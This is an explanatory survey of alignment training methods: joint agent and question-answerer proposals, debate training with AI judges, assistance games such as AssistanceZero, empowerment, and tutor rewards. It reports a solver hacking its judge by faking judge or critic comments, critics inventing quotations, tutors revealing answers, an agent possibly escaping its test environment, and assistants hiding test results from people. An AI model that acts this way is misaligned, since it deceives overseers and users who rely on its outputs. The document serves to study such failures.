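A joint objective can also connect two models with different jobs. This idea comes from a discussion of *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a post about aligning AI built with current methods. The post argues that developers have two bad options. If they train a powerful system from the start with a method such as amplification, they may fall behind competitors who use whatever works best. If they apply the method only after ordinary training, the system may already have its own goals and resist the change.

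Christiano proposed avoiding both problems by training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update improving both. The question-answerer should know everything the agent knows. He argued that if a developer adds it only after training the agent, it cannot use the patterns the agent learned from its main task. Its answers will then be less informed than the agent's actions, so a developer could not rely on them to judge those actions.

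Suppose an agent learning to trade electricity finds that prices tend to rise when a certain power station closes for repairs. A question-answerer trained alongside the agent can use that pattern to explain a purchase, but one added afterwards might know only what people have written about electricity markets. The overseer, relying on its answers, could then reject a sensible trade or approve a harmful one.

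The main uncertainty is how much extra training the model would need to learn to answer questions. A commenter asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI player for the strategy game StarCraft II, would have been as good if it had also learned to answer questions. One reply was that it probably would if trained carefully, but that only an experiment could settle this. Another commenter expected questions about StarCraft to add only a fraction to the training, because answering them uses much the same concepts as playing the game. Even for unrelated questions, this commenter guessed that training would take less than ten times as long.

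Hubinger developed the idea into a more detailed proposal. The agent maximises its reward, minus a penalty when the amplified question-answerer judges that the agent might do something catastrophic. The question-answerer learns to imitate its own amplified version and to give people enough information to predict the agent's actions and the results of those actions. When training ends, the developer discards the agent and uses only the question-answerer.

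Discarding the agent would not prevent harm during training, since a capable agent could try to influence what the question-answerer learns or escape from its test environment. The question-answerer therefore has to be able to spot such behaviour before the agent can do damage.

### Training models to help a judge

Most recent experiments test a simpler, related method. A model gives an answer, another copy criticises it, and a weaker judge, usually also an AI model, decides whether the answer is correct.

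Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success, on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend the answer it was given, which was wrong half the time.

Google DeepMind then tested whether a critic could improve the answers themselves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise them. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training and could solve only about 67% of the unseen problems by itself. It gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six were favourable, the solver earned 0.75 and the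 critic 0.25.

Without a critic, accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

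In the runs without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by writing comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no limit on the length of criticism, the critic won on almost every problem, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. One version of the instructions required the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so at first but rarely by the end, because agreeing with the solver lowered its reward.

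Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry less about a dishonest critic than about a dishonest solver, because users see only the solver's first answer. The critic's job is to make the strongest case it can against the solution. As in distillation, the extra work happens only during training. But false criticism can still mislead the judge, and the solver then learns from the wrong verdict.

Kenton and colleagues ran a further test that is especially close to rewarding a message for what the reader does. They kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic based on correct answers. In one version, the critic earned reward for judging the solution correctly itself, and learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward only if it led the judge to the correct verdict, and progress was slow. The critic could often tell whether a solution was right but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge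 may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

An extra round of debate, in which the solver answered the critic, helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy held up best with the solver's rebuttal, less well with criticism alone, and worst with no critic. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and criticism alone. The arguments themselves were less encouraging, because the critic often invented quotations and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters.

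Other recent studies suggest that these benefits depend on the models and the training method. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Their model could already solve most of the problems, so they limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference.

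It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues replaced training with sampling many outputs and keeping the one the judge rated highest, which takes less compute. Optimising the critic as well as the solver made no measurable difference. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. A fixed critic might be enough when choosing among samples but too easy to exploit in a long training run, which puts more pressure on the judge.

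An untrained critic can help in some cases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. They compared judges that read a critic's objections with judges that read only the model's defense of its own answer. They scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Criticism raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two.

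Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer makes it more likely. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange. With only five pairs, this explanation of when criticism helps is still a hypothesis.

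### Which parts researchers have tried

The 2018 experiments tested the complete amplification loop, but only with imitation, simple tasks and a program in place of the person. The debate experiments tested part of the approval-based version, because a judge decides the reward with help from the model. However, the judge gets only one criticism and sometimes a rebuttal, and doesn't split the question into parts. The judge's own abilities also don't improve as the model learns, whereas in amplification each improvement to the model strengthens its overseer.

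None of these experiments combines a debate reward with an imitation loss towards an amplified person's answers, so they don't test Hubinger's joint procedure or the effect of shifting weight between the two objectives. They also don't train an agent alongside a question-answerer that explains what the agent knows. Because the judges are AIs, the experiments don't test Shah's objection, which concerns how people respond to a model's help. Errors are easy to measure in mathematics and programming, but amplification was designed for questions whose answers are harder to check.

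## Assistance: training an AI to work with a person on a shared task

In amplification, the person and the model both know which question they are trying to answer. An assistant usually starts out knowing only part of the goal. Given a request like "help me with the garden", it has to work out most of what the person wants while doing the job. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation, in which a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what is rewarded.

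### The game and its one-player version

At each step $t$, the person takes an action $a^H_t$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R_t$. Both receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the environment and $\theta$ is the goal. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions. Together they try to maximise

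$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to work published in 2014 and 2016, the second under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The best policy for each player depends on the other's, which makes the full game hard to solve. Developers usually simplify it by fixing the person's policy, in practice with a human model. The person then becomes part of the environment, and the assistant is a single agent that cannot observe everything it needs to know. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Here the hidden part is the goal, so the ideal assistant keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for every possible goal and updates it after each of the person's actions:

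$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

Suppose a person is building a shed, and a flat roof and a pitched roof are equally likely. According to the human model, the person's next block will be a sloping one 60% of the time if the roof is pitched and 10% of the time if it is flat. When the person lays a sloping block, the probability of a pitched roof rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 85.7%. If a correct block earns one point and a wrong block loses one, adding another sloping block now earns 0.857 − 0.143, or about 0.71 points on average. Before the person acted, it would have earned zero on average, so the assistant was right to wait.

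The update depends both on what the person did and on what they would have done with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The dependence also makes assistance games sensitive to errors in the human model. If people who want a flat roof actually lay a sloping block 40% of the time, the correct probability of a pitched roof is only 60%, and the assistant's next block is worth 0.2 points instead of 0.71.

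### Building a house that only one player can see

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on the building game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both players move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, placing and breaking blocks. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. The houses come from a collection that people built for an earlier study, and the test houses do not appear in training.

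Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn the current structure into the planned house. The reward is the fall in this distance:

$$R = d(s_t, \theta) - d(s_{t+1}, \theta)$$

A correct action by either player earns one point, and an incorrect one loses a point. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which contradicts this description.)

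Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, alongside a human model trained by imitation. An assistant trained this way could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. Placing a block raises the reward on average only if the block is more likely to be right than wrong, and an untrained assistant is usually wrong, so early in training it mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points. Learning more from the reward is then hard because the reward is shared, so it also changes with the person's actions, and because even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

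The table shows averages over 1,000 test games.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, plus a loss that encourages correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
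| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous. Suppose 20 blocks remain. The assistant earns ten points if the players lay ten each, but 20 if it shuts the person out and lays them all itself. Under the shared reward, it would earn 20 points by cooperating and get them sooner, so it would have no reason to obstruct the person.

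### Four predictions and five losses

AssistanceZero separates inferring the person's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves with the help of a neural network. That search requires the outcome and reward of each move. In an assistance game, the outcome depends on what the person does next and the reward depends on the person's hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict both.

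Its network reads the history and has four outputs, called heads. The policy head assigns a probability to each assistant action, and the value head estimates the total future reward. For each cell of the grid, the goal head gives the probability of each block type in the finished house. The last head predicts the person's next action.

To choose an action, the search runs many short simulations:

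1. It picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions and works out the resulting state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the network considers possible.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not examined before, where it uses the value head's estimate.
5. It updates its estimates for the actions that led there, and starts again.

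A person's action gives information about the goal, so the search scores it with the goal probabilities from after the action. The assistant's action reveals nothing new about the goal, because the assistant chose it without knowing the plan. Scoring it with the probabilities from before the action gives the same average with less noise.

After each batch of games, training lowers a weighted sum of five losses. In the table, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $G_t$ is the discounted reward the players went on to earn.

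| Loss | Formula | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{search}}, \pi)$ | Trains the policy head to choose as the search did |
| Value | $(V(h_t) - G_t)^2$ | Trains the value head to predict future reward |
| Goal | $-\log p(\theta \mid h_t)$ | Trains the goal head on the true plan, which the developer knows |
| Stability | $\mathrm{KL}(p(\theta \mid h_t),\, p_{\text{old}}(\theta))$ | Keeps goal predictions close to those the network made when it played the game |
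| Person | $-\log p(a^H_t \mid h_t)$ | Trains the network to predict the person's action |

The sum is an unusual joint objective. Reward enters through the value loss and the search. The policy loss is an imitation loss that trains the policy to copy the search, much as a distilled model copies its slower, amplified version. The person loss is also an imitation loss, but the assistant uses what it learns to predict the person's actions rather than to act like them.

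Laidlaw and colleagues added the stability loss because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Without this loss, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap. Removing memory had a far larger effect. A network with no memory of earlier steps contributed nothing, as expected when the only clues to the goal are in the person's past actions. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the policy head had learned what the search found.

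### Which human model makes the best assistant?

Everything described so far depends on a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They then compared eight human models. Two learned only from reward, one using PPO and the other AlphaZero. Three used behaviour cloning on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The other three each combined one of the cloned models with piKL, the planning method that penalises unusual play.

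The table compares the models with the people. Lower cross-entropy means better prediction of real actions, and the last two columns show how much of a house each model builds alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, solo sessions | Cross-entropy, assisted sessions | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
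| Cloning, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Cloning, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Cloning, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 80% | 95% |

The models trained on reward build too fast and predict people badly. The model cloned from all the data predicts single actions best but builds about half as much as people in ten minutes, probably because its errors compound. Adding planning makes predictions slightly less accurate but brings the building speed close to that of people. The balance has to be set by hand. A looser version of piKL built 82% in ten minutes but predicted people less well, while a stricter one predicted them better but built only 65%.

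Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants, and the two models trained only on reward produced the worst.

### Tests against imitation and with people

For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues built two assistants following the first two stages of language model training. The pretrained assistant learned to predict the actions of a cloned human model in 10,000 games, without seeing the plans. It acted when it was confident of what the person would do next. The SFT assistant started from the pretrained one and learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions.

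The piKL human model took 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, and 241 with the SFT assistant. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it took 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house.

After a practice round, sixteen people then built a house under four conditions in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The SFT assistant averaged 1.7, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Participants were impressed that the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the remaining wrong blocks.

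The study is good evidence that an assistant trained with a human model can help real people, but weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the usual way of training chatbots. The SFT assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation with access to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include RLHF, because a single action, such as a step to the left or right, is hard to judge on its own.

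### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same method to chatbots. In their proposal, messages are the actions, a written task description is the hidden goal, one language model simulates the user, and another evaluates whether the conversation completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have an incentive to ask questions, because understanding the task better increases its later reward.

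Several projects have tried parts of this plan. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating how the conversation could continue and judging the results, so a question can earn reward for leading to a better answer. UserRL, which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trains assistants with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and puzzles. Its test with real people had only five participants, and Pranav M R and colleagues warn that information may have leaked into it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) treats the simulated user as part of the environment's dynamics, so an assistant can learn to work well with simulated users who behave differently from real ones.

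### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asks about everything is tiresome, so it should ask a question only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting on the more likely meaning has an expected value of 0.7, while asking first is worth 1 minus the burden of the question. The assistant should ask if that burden is less than 0.3.

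The answer changes if the user can correct a mistake. If a correction lowers the value of the result by 0.2, acting at once is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.94, and a question is worth asking only if it lowers the value by less than 0.06. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that makes this comparison each time it replies (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each meaning. The assistant then simulates the answers to possible questions and estimates how much they would improve the result.

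The method needs no training. On a test of household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences while asking roughly a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and generally asked fewer questions when allowed more reasoning. All the users were simulated, though by a different model from the one the assistant used to predict them.

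Pranav M R and colleagues trained the skill into the model instead. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, based on the small open model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what was asked. It then wrote its own description of the image. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of hidden details, the reward for description $y$ is

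$$r(y) = \frac{\text{number of details in } \mathcal{H} \text{ that } y \text{ contains}}{\text{number of details in } \mathcal{H}}$$

This downstream reward measures how much of the missing information the assistant recovered. A judge can check this exactly because the developer removed the information. For each request, training compared 32 conversations and reinforced those in which the assistant recovered more than average.

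When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% afterwards, so it had learned to ask better questions but not to guess better. When it could choose when to stop, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details. Training with users who lost patience did not help it with impatient users. With them, that version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users.

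In a study with 76 people, each participant described a photograph to the assistant and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. By one measure, the images' similarity to the photograph also increased about twice as much. However, the average exchange grew from 195 words to 267, because the trained assistant's questions were longer and drew longer answers.

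Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could always give a definite answer, but someone planning a kitchen may not know what they want until they see a few options. The reward also gives every hidden detail the same weight, though a person may care about only two or three.

### Empowerment: helping without knowing the goal

An assistant could avoid the problem of inferring goals by making whatever the person does more effective. Researchers call a person's influence over the future empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures it as the mutual information between the person's current action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$:

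$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a person in a hallway is equally likely to try any of four doors. If all four are open and lead to different rooms, the action determines the outcome, and the mutual information between them is 2 bits. If boxes block every door, all four actions leave the person in the hallway and the mutual information is zero. An assistant that maximises mutual information will clear the boxes without needing to know which room the person wants.

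The paper proves that empowerment over a long enough horizon gives a lower bound on the reward people achieve on average. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with an empowering assistant, 69 with a random one and 39 with one that tried to infer the reward.

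*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to assistants that complete code as a programmer types. Much of a program is predictable, and typing those parts gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write them and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

Ellis and colleagues built the training data by cutting each program at a random point and having a language model estimate the probability of what followed. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and then 0.34. With a threshold of 0.80, the example ends after three tokens, and the assistant learns to leave the fourth to the programmer.

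The training is plain imitation, with no reward or user feedback. Empowerment only determines where each example ends, and predictability is only an approximate guide to it. Predictable text always has low empowerment, but unpredictable text can too. For example, a programmer can word a comment in many ways, which makes it hard to predict, but the wording doesn't affect what the program does.

On 554 programming problems, a simulated programmer solved more than twice as many with the trained Llama model as with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try two assistants, one trained this way and one untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

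| Result per person | Empowerment training | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

78% of participants said they would rather use the assistant trained for empowerment (p = 0.015). Judging from the study's figures, they accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 of the other assistant's, so they preferred the one that wrote less for them. It learned this restraint from finished programs, whereas Cursor's Tab model learned similar restraint from millions of rejected suggestions. The study used competition-style problems, and everyday code may be harder to predict.

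### Tutors rewarded for what students do later

A tutor and a student work together on the student's learning, but the tutor can easily do the student's part by solving the problem. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) trained a tutor called TutorRL on a weighted sum of two scores: how often a simulated student solves the problem after the conversation, and how highly other models rate the teaching. With no weight on the teaching score, the tutor would probably give away many answers, because the student can still see what the tutor said when solving the problem.

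Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. After the conversation, the student attempts a new problem of the same kind. The student can see its own messages, but the tutor's are hidden, so help counts only if the student has put it into its own words. If the student's success rate was $p_0$ before the lesson and rises to $p_1$, the reward before a small deduction for length is

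$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

A rise from 25% to 70% gives the tutor a reward of 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. If the tutor says anything false or reveals the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead.

That last rule was still needed with the new test. A tutor trained without the two rules gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, and its students improved just as much. Giving the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it did not lower it either, so training did not remove the habit. To solve the dependence problem from the earlier homework example, the developer must therefore test students without the tutor and also either penalise the unwanted help or make the exam hard enough to detect the harm it does.

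With the rules in place, the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often. It also stopped setting independent work, because each training conversation covered only one problem and the benefit would have come after it ended. An automatic judge preferred the largest version's replies to a human teacher's 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. The simulated student was a language model whose parameters never changed, so it could "learn" only by writing useful notes to itself. Macina and colleagues leave open whether the tutor's skill carries over to human students.

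*StudentSim* (2026) gives some evidence that training with a better simulated student produces a better tutor. A chess tutor trained with a purpose-built student model did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and a study with human participants also showed gains.

The largest trial with real students tested a way of choosing practice problems and did not train the chatbot that talked with students. For *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same chatbot, but half got practice problems in a fixed order and half got problems that an algorithm chose for them. The algorithm treated the course as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) in which the student's ability was hidden. It estimated ability from the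 student's attempts at problems and conversations with the chatbot, simulated several sequences of problems, and picked the difficulty of the next problem.

Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. The effect is modest, but it was measured on the outcome schools care about, and few of the other methods in this section have been tested this way.

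### Does sharing a reward remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive for deception because the assistant's success depends on the person's true goal, not on their feedback. An example in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) supports this. An assistant installs software, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person shouldn't run it. If the assistant turns on the log, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, which a model trained on approval might learn to hide.

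But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with exactly the same goal as the person can have reasons to hide information. For example, its only way to show which software versions are compatible may be to remove the others from a list. It may also misrepresent the available options to find out which one the person prefers. Both reasons disappear if the two can communicate freely and the person makes good use of what they learn.

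Human error gives an assistant another reason to withhold information, even when it and the person can communicate. Suppose a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human choice, in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, the person compares an average value of 4 with 0 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person compares 1 with 0 half the time and chooses wrongly in more than a quarter of those cases. This lowers the overall average to 3.86, so the best assistant shows the summary.

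Most people would welcome a good summary, but the reasoning is harmless only if the human model is right. Suppose one in ten of an assistant's plans has a serious flaw. Carrying out a sound plan gives a reward of 1, carrying out a flawed one gives -2, and dropping a plan gives 0. The assistant can show or hide test results that would reveal any flaw. The table gives the average reward if people always drop flawed plans when they see the results.

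| | Share of sound plans that people carry out | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Results hidden | 100% | 0.70 |
| Results shown, real people | 95% | 0.86 |
| Results shown, according to a faulty human model | 50% | 0.45 |

An assistant trained with the faulty model will hide the results, even though it shares the person's goal and showing the results would have been better. A shared reward removes the incentive to win undeserved approval, but it guarantees honesty only to the extent that the model of the human is accurate. The Minecraft experiments were very unlikely to reveal this problem, because both players saw the whole building and the assistant could not send messages.

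For a chatbot, the reward would also have to come from a judge. Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception if the judge knows the full task and is as capable as the assistant. If the assistant can fool the judge, though, it again has an incentive to deceive.

### When the person's aim is harmful

An assistance game gives the assistant no reason to refuse a harmful goal, because the assistant adopts the person's goal as its own. If the person wants to commit a burglary, the best assistant is the one that helps most effectively. An assistant trained to increase the person's empowerment also has no reason to refuse, because it never considers the goal. It would open a locked door for a burglar as readily as for the owner. The theorem that links empowerment to reward averages over goals spread evenly across all states, so it gives destructive outcomes as much weight as good ones.

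Empowerment can also work against a harmless aim. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. Being parents will limit their choice of holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason.

An assistant can disempower other people even when its user means no harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a grid world in which an assistant moves boxes to increase one user's empowerment. Depending on the setup, the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant (such as one that acts at random) did in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and the rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even in the same worlds.

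A developer could add a weighted term for the bystander's empowerment to the objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops an objective from the goals people might have, without trying to learn their actual goals. This approach still requires a model of how people behave given their goals, so it could also fail if that model is wrong. Another option is an imitation loss on examples of good refusals, but the developer would have to decide in advance which requests an assistant should refuse.
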